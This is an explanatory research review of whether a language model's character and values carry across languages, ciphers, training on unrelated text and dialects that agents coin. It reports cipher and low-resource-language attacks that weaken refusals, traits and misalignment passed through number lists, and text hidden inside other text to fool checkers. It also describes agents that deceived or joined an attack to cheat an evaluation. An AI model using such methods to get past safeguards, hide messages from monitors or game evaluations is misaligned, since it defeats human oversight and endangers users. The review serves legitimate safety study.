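| English, fine-tuned directly | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Korean, with English vector | 3.00 | 3.15 | 4.44 |
| Chinese, with English vector | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

The high version added 1.29 points in Korean and 1.50 in Chinese. The low version took off only 0.15 and 0.12 points, compared with 0.85 in English. One possible reason is that all ten vectors overlap, as Sun and colleagues found, because they all come from training on everyday dialogue. If a chattier style alone makes a model seem more extraverted, it would strengthen the high version's effect and nearly cancel the low version's.

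Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode underlying traits and don't depend on English wording. The large increases partly support this, but a questionnaire mostly measures how a model describes itself, and a model can call itself outgoing in Korean without sounding outgoing to a Korean reader. Both target models also come from the Llama model that supplied the vectors, so the result is weak evidence about models with separate origins.

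According to Yoo and colleagues, Kim and Kang (2026) found that activation directions for an "evil" persona also transfer between languages, more effectively from high-resource languages to low-resource ones than the other way round. Similarly, in the refusal experiments, the English direction worked in Bashkir but the Bashkir direction had no effect in English.

The asymmetry could arise because models handle small languages partly through representations they learned from large ones, or because researchers measure directions less accurately in small languages. Researchers could test this by computing the English direction from fewer examples until it was as noisy as the Bashkir one. If it still worked better in Bashkir than the Bashkir direction did in English, noise wouldn't explain the asymmetry.

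A developer who accidentally gives a model a bad trait in English can't assume that the trait will stay in English. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models, on unsafe English text and looked for wider misbehaviour in eight languages. It concluded that circuits shared between languages can spread such failures.

### A Socratic persona in seven languages

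*Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (Malíčková, 2026) provides the most direct test of a trained conversational manner. Malíčková trained Llama 3.1 8B to reply with brief, probing questions instead of the usual obliging assistant style. The training used 1,458 conversation pairs, followed by 440 comparisons that favoured a short question over a long, compliant answer. Slovak was the source language.

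The test used ten messages in each of seven languages, about matters such as procrastination, tiredness and doubt. Before training, the model averaged more than 18 words per reply and almost never ended with a question. Afterwards, the results were:

| Language | Replies ending in a question | Average words per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 60% | 4.1 |
| English | 30% | 4.8 |
| French | 20% | 5.3 |
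| Italian | 10% | 5.1 |
| Slovak | 0% | 3.2 |
| German | 0% | 5.6 |
| Portuguese | 0% | 5.8 |

The short style appeared in every language, but the questions didn't. Malíčková attributes the missing questions to some languages breaking into many tokens and to their distance from the training language. The table gives little support for this explanation. The model asked no questions in Slovak, the training language, so the zeros in other languages aren't evidence that the habit was lost in transfer. Spanish and Portuguese are also closely related, yet at opposite ends of the table.

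Ten messages per language are also too few for a firm comparison. A model that asks a question in 30% of its replies would ask none in about one of every 35 sets of ten replies, so the difference between English and German could be chance. In a second evaluation, Malíčková counted a question anywhere in a longer exchange. The rate in German was then nearly 48%, about the same as in English, but it stayed low in Slovak, at 6.9%.

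The question mark is a crude measure of success. When a user wrote "I feel like a burden to everyone", the trained model answered "Who and what?", which counts as a success although few people would find it thoughtful or kind. Malíčková acknowledges that very short questions can seem hostile to vulnerable people, and that the score doesn't measure whether a reply is appropriate.

### Manner and substance

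Still, the two habits might not transfer equally well, because asking a good counter-question requires noticing what the user has overlooked, while a model can be brief in every reply without understanding the user. For example, if someone expects 400 café customers a day in a village of 900, asking "How many days?" is less useful than asking about the village.

Refusal is similar in that a model may be able to refuse in any language, but it first has to recognise that a request is harmful. A manner that applies to every reply may therefore carry over more easily than conduct that depends on the meaning of a message. The refusal studies give this idea moderate support, because they cover many languages and several model families, and because changing the models' activations changed their behaviour. The support would be stronger if the studies had consistently checked whether the models understood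 the requests. The Socratic test adds very little beyond showing that short replies can carry over.

In languages Claude knows well, its tone varied while its political positions mostly held, which counts against a general rule that manner survives and substance doesn't. In a language a model barely understands, judgment may fail first and leave only simple habits, such as short replies. Nobody appears to have measured both manner and substance in the same model across large and small languages.

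## Traits carried by text that does not mention them

In the experiments on ciphers and small languages, a model had to work out what a message said before its trained values could apply. Traits can pass from one model to another through text that is unrelated to those traits. Most of the evidence concerns simple stated preferences, such as a favourite animal, while some concerns harmful conduct and almost none concerns tone.

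### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. The latest version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In their experiments, a teacher model that has a trait writes text unrelated to it. A student model trains on that text, and the researchers then check whether the student has picked up the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models with downloadable weights. They told the teacher that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the instruction about cats. They then asked the student about its favourite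 animal in 50 different ways. Some students answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", which is a rare hint that manner can be passed on along with a preference.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students in the original study named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code, though number lists gave the strongest results. Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but the student still gave harmful replies. Such students seem to be less misaligned than their teachers. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), they gave misaligned answers less often under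 every training method tested.

### Paraphrases that contradict the teacher

Lists of numbers are easy to filter, but developers mostly train models on prose, where word choice could carry a preference. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, fixed the meaning of the prose in advance. They instructed the teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and asked it for faithful paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A judge model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained words related to the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the rest.

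Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls.

Gisler and colleagues then had the same teachers paraphrase insults to their favourite animal, including a sentence that called dolphins vicious bullies. The students' preference still rose by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain this, because a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect. The teachers also didn't tone the insults down much. Among the samples that the second judge flagged, the researchers found seven softened or reversed sentences about dolphins and two about eagles.

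This matters for character training because developers often train a model on text written by another model or by the model itself. The last stage of Maiya and colleagues' method, for example, uses conversations the model held with itself. Reading those conversations for unwanted opinions might not reveal everything the model will learn from them.

### Why teacher and student need a common starting point

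Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mainly occurs when teacher and student are the same model. This suggests that the numbers don't contain an ordinary message about owls, which any capable model should be able to pick up.

The numbers seem to work through associations specific to each network. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research which found that making one model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087", and that showing it "087" could make it favour owls. The link is an accident of how that network stores words and numbers, and a copy of the network shares it. When the copy learns to write "087" more often, its preference for owls can rise too. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) found that the numbers that shift a model's favourite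 animal vary between models, even those that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data.

Cloud and colleagues also have a mathematical argument, which a simplified version can illustrate. Let both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and suppose that a small change $\delta$ to the weights gives the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the original by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. The student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step changes its weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

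$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different weights has a different $J$, and its output differs from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument covers a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher only had an instruction in its prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such an instruction acts much like a direction added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a closely aligned direction. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. They also found that a direction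 from one model did little to predict the numbers another model wrote under the same instruction.

### Weak transfer between different models

A trait can pass from a teacher model to a student model even when the two don't share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that share some parts of their history and differ in others. They trained many students on number lists from teachers with an added preference for an animal, then counted the students that liked the animal more than every control student did. The controls were trained on numbers from a model with no added preference.

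| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, pre-training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

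All of these shares are well above chance, but the typical gain is tiny when the teacher and student are different models. The last column leaves out students that didn't beat the controls, so the average effect across all students is even smaller. The advantage of a shared model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token instead of from its finished text.

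Tang and colleagues also built lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number. In three versions of Pythia, a very small model, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. In four larger OLMo models, they kept only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of GPT-4.1 nano and other chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The trait therefore depends largely on how often each number appears in some models, and on the numbers' order and the prompts they were generated for in others.

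### A topic or an attitude

Most of these studies use teacher models that express love for something, so they don't show whether the student learns the attitude or just the subject. Amjith and colleagues added teachers that express hatred of cats. Students of those teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The attitude did transfer when the subject was the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

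The traits also transfer imprecisely. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained after training, and found that a teacher that loved emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald" in its student. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. If the gains were random, this would have happened in about 97% of cases, so the students did learn something about the teacher's favourite.

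A developer who cares about character needs to know which of these is happening, because a student that picked up honesty only as a topic might talk about honesty more often without being any more honest.

Some evidence suggests that behavior can also be transmitted this way. In Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues' *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that cheated at computer chess produced lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students also learned from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

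### A preference that depends on the model's name

A trait acquired in this way can nearly disappear when the opening instruction changes. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT. They then asked the trained model about animals, keeping its weights the same across three tests. Wolves appeared in 97.9% of replies under the same instruction, 13.0% with no opening instruction, and 0.9% when the instruction identified the model as Qwen.

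A cipher changes much more of the prompt than a name does, so a trait like this would probably not survive enciphering. Ordinary character training may produce sturdier traits because it uses varied conversations, while every example in this experiment had the same opening and kind of task.

Nief and colleagues go further and call the whole effect an artefact of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia with full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't essential, though the training settings clearly matter a great deal.

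### Personas in answers to nonsense questions

Subliminal learning changes the student's weights. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop study, tested whether a model can pick up a persona from unrelated text in its prompt, without any training.

Radmard had a model play one of two personas, one that gave sound advice and one that gave dangerous advice on a single subject, such as medicine, finance or sport. After the model had answered some questions on that subject, Radmard asked it nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" and recorded how strongly it leaned towards yes or no. Those leanings often revealed which persona the model had been playing.

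Next, Radmard chose the most revealing questions, attached the answers typical of one persona, and placed the list in a fresh conversation. The questions were the same for both personas, so only the pattern of yes and no could carry any information. To measure the effect, Radmard used sound and dangerous answers written earlier. Let $\ell_{\text{good}}(c)$ and $\ell_{\text{bad}}(c)$ be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to each kind after reading a list $c$, and let $c_0$ be the same list with random answers. The score is

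$$\left[\ell_{\text{good}}(c) - \ell_{\text{bad}}(c)\right] - \left[\ell_{\text{good}}(c_0) - \ell_{\text{bad}}(c_0)\right].$$

A negative score means the list moved the model towards dangerous advice. In Mistral Small 24B, answers from the dangerous personas had this effect on every subject, including those on which the persona had given no bad advice. The effect was less consistent in Llama 3.1 8B, where only the lists made after medical advice reliably affected every subject.

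When Radmard kept the dangerous advice in the conversation but removed the persona instruction before asking Mistral the nonsense questions, the resulting answers made the model safer instead of less safe. Radmard suggests that the model had become defensive after seeing bad advice it couldn't account for, and that its answers carried this defensive persona. That's possible, but it was a guess made after the fact. The study also picked the questions that best separated the personas and measured probabilities rather than actual replies, so the effect would presumably be much weaker in an ordinary conversation.

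### Traces of a trait and conduct in code

These experiments support the claim that a model's traits can leave traces in almost any kind of output. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds eight more tasks, and animal preferences passed to the student model through all of them. Not every trait transfers, though. When the task was writing summaries, a love of whales passed to the student almost every time and a love of giraffes never did. Blank and colleagues likewise found four animals, including the giraffe, for which neither steering nor subliminal learning worked in Qwen.

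None of these experiments tested whether a model keeps its values when it writes in code. The teachers got their traits from ordinary English or from training, and the researchers questioned the students in ordinary language. A model has no occasion to be frank, kind or cautious when it continues a list of numbers. It could leave traces of its usual persona throughout a reply in cipher and still flatter the café owner by saying that 400 customers a day sounds wonderful. Li and colleagues did test how models behave in cipher, and found that flattery and harmful replies increased.

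Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a trait that affects its advice, such as bluntness about business plans, and then sending it a plan for a café in a cipher it reads well. If the decoded replies were as blunt as its replies in plain text, the trait would have survived in the model's behavior.

### Fluent text with a second message inside

Traces of this kind are accidental, but people can also hide messages on purpose. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, showed that even a fairly small language model can hide one passage inside an unrelated one. In their examples, the same attack on Julius Caesar is hidden in a speech praising him and in a recipe for roast boar. Anyone with the key can recover it exactly.

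They used a language model to measure how probable the disguised texts and 1,000 real Reddit posts were, and the disguised texts fell within the normal range. The disguised texts were usually less probable than the passages they concealed, and a careful reader may notice slips, such as "He should in no way been killed" in the speech about Caesar. Still, neither the subject nor the tone of the visible text reveals the hidden one.

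A text's surface tone is therefore weak evidence of what produced it when someone has a reason to disguise the source. People deliberately used a special program to hide the messages here, so this doesn't mean that models hide messages in ordinary conversation. Norelli and Bronstein imagine a company that hides an unfiltered model's answers inside a safe model's replies, so that anyone checking those replies would see only the safe model's polite tone.

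## Dialects that AI agents develop among themselves

Conversations between AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools and a memory, can become hard to follow without anyone planning it, unlike the messages Norelli and Bronstein hid on purpose. The best-known case comes from Emergence, a New York company whose findings the Guardian and El País reported on 15 September 2026. The experiment shows that the agents' writing style changed, but provides very little evidence about their values.

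### Ten agents in each of eight towns

Most tests of agents last minutes or hours. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that such tests miss behaviour that develops over weeks, so Emergence built simulated towns where agents live together for long periods. The dialect appeared in the second run, which Emergence describes in *Emergence World 2*.

*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same ten agents lived in eight parallel towns for 16 days, under the same rules. Seven towns each ran on a single model: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth mixed several models. The agents could read real news and use more than 120 tools. They also had roles, a currency and a reputation system, according to SmarterArticles'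 *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentator's essay.

Nobody asked the agents to coin phrases or rewarded them for it. One agent began to warn others that "ledger remembers who", meaning that their actions were on record and would count against them. Other agents took up the phrase and used it about 5,000 times (Fernández de Lis gives slightly fewer, SmarterArticles slightly more). Three other phrases have exact counts, and dividing each by ten agents and 16 days gives a rough rate:

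| Phrase | Town | Meaning | Uses | Uses per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cold read" | mixed | a check by someone with no stake in the result | 1,472 | 9 |
| "name-first" | Claude | putting your own name to a claim and so taking responsibility for it | 1,065 | 7 |
| "clean null" | GPT | a confirmed absence of any signal, treated as evidence | 863 | 5 |

Within days, the researchers could no longer follow a large share of the messages in some towns. The share approached 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, and exceeded 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek town but stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns for almost the whole run. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

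The towns had the same agents and rules, so the differences must come from the models or from chance. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that Emergence ran each town only once. Ten agents that copy one another's phrases are closer to one observation than to ten, so a second run could easily reverse the order of GPT and Claude. The gap between Gemini and Mistral is much larger, but nobody knows how much of it would remain in repeat runs.

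### A secret language or ordinary jargon

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is typical of the headlines, and El País's wording even suggests that the agents meant to exclude people. Baronchelli points out that the experiment does not show a wholly new language or deliberate hiding. Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) is more modest, describing the agents as using "familiar words in some very unfamiliar ways".

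One Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". This looks like nonsense to a reader who doesn't know that a "cold hand" is an independent reviewer. It means that the paper went through three such reviews and became more honest with each. SmarterArticles calls this compression, since a reader who learns a few terms can work out the rest.

That explanation doesn't cover messages whose technical terms didn't clearly refer to anything, or phrases such as "mouthless action-change", which the researchers couldn't decode. Giving new readers a glossary would help to distinguish jargon from bad writing. If they could then follow most of the messages, the agents were using jargon. If not, much of the text may have been bad writing that the agents themselves may not have understood.

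A phrase can also become popular without making messages hard to understand. SmarterArticles attributes the warning about the ledger to an agent running on Mistral's model, yet the Mistral town's messages remained among the easiest to read.

Shared words can spread without a plan. Baronchelli has studied this since 2006 with the Naming Game, a model in which agents meet in pairs and one proposes a name for an object. If the other agent already knows the name, both keep it and forget the alternatives. If not, it adds the name to its list. Repeated meetings can lead the whole population to a single name, although no agent leads the group or sees all of it. Baronchelli and colleagues later found similar conventions among people and among language models. Agents in Emergence's towns had even more reason to reuse a phrase, because their neighbours remembered earlier conversations and a short expression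 could replace a full explanation.

Agents do develop something closer to a new language when they can say only a limited amount. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handled a simulated emergency in which each knew only part of the situation and had a limited message budget. When the agents could also review what had gone wrong, the more capable models developed non-English codes with rules for generating new words and sentences. New agents could learn these codes, sometimes even when they ran on models too weak to invent one. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presents the project as a way to study how communication evolves in populations of agents.

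The Emergence dialect is an unusual encoding because it keeps ordinary words but changes what some of them mean, whereas a cipher changes only how words look. "Cold" and "hand" still reach the model as familiar tokens, so habits that depend on familiar text are more likely to work than they are in a cipher. But those habits might respond to the words' ordinary meanings instead of their new ones. If agents came to call a theft a "cold read", a model might miss the harm because the phrase sounds innocent.

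### Whether the agents' values changed

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether the agents' values or cooperation changed as the dialect grew. Fernández de Lis mentions episodes of deliberate deception in the same experiment, but doesn't say whether they became more common as messages became harder to read. Comparing the towns wouldn't show whether the dialect had any effect, because they ran on different models, which may differ in honesty anyway.

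The best-documented phrases are mostly about taking responsibility and checking claims. The models' trained concern for honesty might have survived in new words, but the phrases alone don't show that, because an agent can talk constantly about honest review and still lie. SmarterArticles offers a more mundane explanation, that agents with a reputation to lose need words for trust.

It also matters whether the reputation system had any effect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which examined the logs of Emergence's first run, found that a quantity called Influence had no effect and that the agents' reports had no consequences. If the ledger in the second run did affect what agents could do, the warning about it was useful advice. Otherwise, the warning was false, and its popularity would be poor evidence of honesty.

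Outsiders can't yet check much of this. According to SmarterArticles, Emergence had not released the second run's full transcripts by late September. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports asking Emergence for the simulation's engine on 30 October and receiving no answer by the time the paper was finished. The paper uses a smaller world of its own instead, with 39 tools and two or three simulated days, and cautions that its results may not hold in the original.

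Baronchelli describes another case in which conventions and misconduct did occur together. Agents running in OpenAI's evaluations found a shared message board and developed rules for signing messages, sharing files and managing common resources. They came to treat terms such as "HOLD" and "VETO" as binding. Some of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hoping to cheat on an evaluation. Investigators from METR and Redwood found that some agents recognised the attack as wrong and outside their task but joined because helping the group seemed useful.

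Baronchelli thinks the conventions helped to organise the attack but didn't cause it. The agents could still recognise wrongdoing, so the failure was in what they did about it. In an earlier experiment, Baronchelli and colleagues found that a group of language models can develop a bias that none of its members has alone. Questioning one agent from a town might therefore miss a change in how the whole town behaves.

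### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

In an earlier case, tone and subject changed along with the form of the writing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, describes 200 30-turn conversations between two copies of the model. They had no task, only a brief invitation to talk freely.

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the two copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic terms. By the 30th turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, emoji messages or near-empty replies that stood for silence. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average.

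Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to move towards from different starting points. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Having a task or role evidently made the state less common.

These counts measure subject and style, not whether Claude became less honest or less careful, or whether it would have told the café owner that 400 customers a day was too many. But two copies that keep praising each other do look more flattering than a normal assistant, and unlike agents with a shared workload, they had no practical reason to write this way.

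### Whether the persona or the language shifts first

In the Claude conversations, the subject changed while the text was still ordinary English, and the Sanskrit and emoji came later. This suggests that each copy gradually took on the persona of a mystic and then wrote like one. An experiment by Lu and colleagues supports this possibility, since steering other models away from the assistant persona made them write in a mystical style.

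A change in persona that comes before a change in style doesn't necessarily cause it. A long discussion of consciousness could change both, even if the style took longer to change. Practical requests brought the models that Lu and colleagues tested back towards their default persona, but two copies of Claude with no task had no user to make such requests. Style could also affect persona, because each poetic message becomes part of the text that the other copy continues.

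Some evidence also supports the opposite order. Gemini gave more harmful replies in Li and colleagues' cipher even after harmless lessons, so a change of encoding can affect conduct before any drift in conversation. The Emergence phrases might not involve the persona at all, since hospital staff also develop a lot of shorthand in their first weeks together without becoming different people.

Behaviour can also change while the language stays the same. *SCARCE* (2026) studied agents negotiating in a shared coding system and found visible drift in their behaviour over four stages of a run. Word choice and three-word sequences in the agents' private reasoning barely changed. The share of new vocabulary fell from about 50% to 12%, but this happens in most long exchanges as speakers run out of new words. Because *SCARCE* measured private reasoning, it could have missed a dialect in the agents'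 messages to each other. Even so, someone who watched only for strange wording in that reasoning would have missed the change in behaviour.

### Measuring each turn

A proper test would record language and persona separately at every turn. For language, new readers could try to restate each message in plain English, with and without a glossary of the terms used so far. Let $L_t$ be the share of messages at turn $t$ that they get wrong without the glossary. For persona, researchers could use models with public weights and measure how far each reply lies from the default on the Assistant Axis, which gives a distance $P_t$. A simple model of the two is

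$$P_{t+1} = a\,P_t + b\,L_t, \qquad L_{t+1} = c\,L_t + d\,P_t.$$

If $d$ is clearly positive and $b$ is close to zero, persona changes tend to come before language changes. The reverse result would suggest that language changes come first. If $d$ and $b$ are both positive, each kind of change contributes to the other.

Values need to be measured separately. At each turn, researchers could copy the conversation, ask the copy a test question and then discard the copy, so that the question never affects the original. They might ask for a frank opinion of the café plan, or offer the agent a gain at a neighbour's expense. A question in plain English might restore the usual register, as the short exchanges in *ContextEcho* did, and hide the drift it was meant to detect. The researchers should therefore question some copies in plain English and others in the dialect.

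Because a change of subject could still affect both measures, the researchers would also need to intervene. In one set of towns, a separate model could rewrite every message and stored memory in plain English before an agent reads it. In another, activation capping could hold the agents near their default persona while leaving them free to coin phrases. Each version would need many runs. If agents in the first set still became more deceptive or flattering, the dialect couldn't be the cause.

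## Four explanations of where character is held

Whether a dialect could change the agents' values depends on what a model's character is tied to. It might be tied to the familiar look of ordinary text, to the role the model infers from a conversation, or to the meaning of the words. The main experiments all bear on this, but they changed different things and measured different things:

| Case | What changed | Did the model have to learn the code? | What researchers measured | Shift |
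|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Base64 | request and reply in a known code | no | answers to harmful requests | 3% → 34% |
| GPT-4 in a Caesar cipher | cipher, expert role and sample exchanges | no, but the prompt explained it | unsafe replies about crime | 0% → 73.4% with harmful samples, 25.6% with harmless ones |
| Gemini 3 Flash in a new cipher | cipher, harmless lessons | yes, from the prompt | harmful replies | 1% → 11% |
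| Claude 4 Sonnet in the same cipher | cipher, harmless lessons | yes, from the prompt | harmful replies | 0% → 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the same cipher | cipher, some harmful lessons | yes, from the prompt | siding with the user | 52.0% → 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba | language | no | requests not refused | 1.9% → 82.9%, including misreadings |
| Claude in 20 languages | language and users | no | values in real conversations | largest on warmth against rigour |
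| Qwen3-32B in 31 languages | language | no | direction of the Assistant Axis | cosine with English from 0.911 down to 0.378 |
| Students trained on number lists | training text unrelated to the trait | no | favourite animal or tree | 12% → over 60% |
| Agents in Emergence's towns | phrases the agents coined | they made it up | messages people couldn't follow | up to about 55%, values not measured |

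The largest changes in conduct come from tests of refusal, though harmful samples and misread requests inflate some of them.

The cases show that a model's conduct can change while it still understands the text, but which conduct changes varies. Claude's tone changed between widely used languages, while its political positions mostly stayed the same. In ciphers, models refused less and flattered more, but nobody measured tone. The number lists differ because a trait passed from teacher to student through text unrelated to it, mainly when both were copies of the same model.

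### Refusal as a habit of the opening words

Safety training may teach little more than how to begin a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base model, which has had no safety training. When they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

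A base model knows from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, so it can complete a refusal unaided. Safety training therefore only has to make the opening likely. To see whether this is what happens, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers $y$ to requests $x$ and compared the two models' predictions at each token position $k$:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

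Here $\pi$ is a model's set of probabilities for the next token, and $D_k$ is zero when both models assign the same probabilities. $D_k$ was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is because people don't write training examples in which an assistant starts to help with a crime and then stops, and because a model that nearly always refuses at once rarely gets penalised for what it would have written later.

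They didn't test ciphers, but their account is easy to extend to them. An enciphered "I cannot" consists of tokens that safety training never made likely, so refusal should be weakest when the reply is in code. The Base64 results from 2023 fit this prediction, because GPT-4 complied far more often when both the request and the reply were encoded than when only the request was. So does the finding by Li and colleagues that practice at refusing in cipher helped a great deal, while practice at refusing in English barely helped.

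This account does not easily explain why Claude 4 Sonnet mostly refused in a cipher that was new to it. It also does not easily explain the rise in flattery, because frank answers have no standard opening for a cipher to disrupt.

The depth of safety training also varies with the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and got about three times as much total suppression of unsafe text as the standard method. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Qi and colleagues' models are old, and a newer one may depend less on the first words of its response.

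A model can also keep track of harm long after a reply has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the model's activations there. The further a harmful reply had gone, the more clearly those activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply, so the model had the information, but it showed clearly only where an assistant turn was about to begin.

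### A persona inferred from the conversation

That result fits better with the persona selection model, in which the assistant is a character that the network simulates. For any training example, Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give that reply to that input. On their account, training on the example makes the assistant more like that character, which is why a model that learns to write insecure code may go on to express a wish to harm people.

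The same reasoning applies to a prompt. Suppose the speaker is either the usual assistant or someone who helps with covert schemes. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading the text are

$$\frac{P(\text{covert} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{assistant} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{covert})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{assistant})} \times \frac{P(\text{covert})}{P(\text{assistant})}.$$

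As an invented example, suppose the odds of the covert speaker start at 1 to 99, and a cipher is five times as likely in a conversation with that speaker. Seeing a cipher raises the odds to 5 to 99, which is still a probability of less than 5%. Three sample exchanges with harmful answers, each 20 times as likely from the covert speaker, then raise the odds by a factor of 8,000 if they count as independent evidence, and the covert speaker becomes almost certain. This example shows why a cipher might have little effect alone but a large effect when combined with harmful samples.

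Gemini's results follow this pattern, since its harmful replies became common only when some lessons were harmful. SelfCipher fits even better, since it produced mostly unsafe replies without any encoding. The persona account can also explain the flattery, because a character could get worse in several ways at once. Claude 4 Sonnet again showed the opposite pattern, giving more harmful replies after harmless lessons than after partly harmful ones.

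Strange text may not always work as a clue, though. Marks and colleagues discuss meaningless strings, found by automated search, that cause a model to comply with harmful requests. They doubt that such a string works as evidence of a more compliant assistant. They guess that it exploits a fault in the network, which still simulates the assistant, but badly, much as a character in a story might behave differently because the author was drunk.

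A cipher could be a clue that leads the model to play a different but coherent character, or a burden that causes lapses in its usual assistant character. GPT-4.1 mini's repetitive prose and invented words look like lapses. Its increased flattery looks less like one, because guessing doesn't explain it.

Some inputs seem to make a model stop acting as an assistant altogether. When Claude Opus 4.5 received only a programmer's placeholder in curly braces, it replied with the rest of a computer program. Base64 also appears mostly in code and data, so a model could in principle continue an encoded message like a file instead of answering it. The 2023 tests suggest this is uncommon, since none of GPT-4's replies to Base64 requests were unclear.

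However, the assistant's preferences can also affect text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a pleasant task and a harmful one. The model had the coin land in favor of the pleasant task 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. The base model was usually close to even across many versions of the test. The text was in ordinary English, but it was written in the user's voice, so a habit limited to the assistant's replies can't explain the result.

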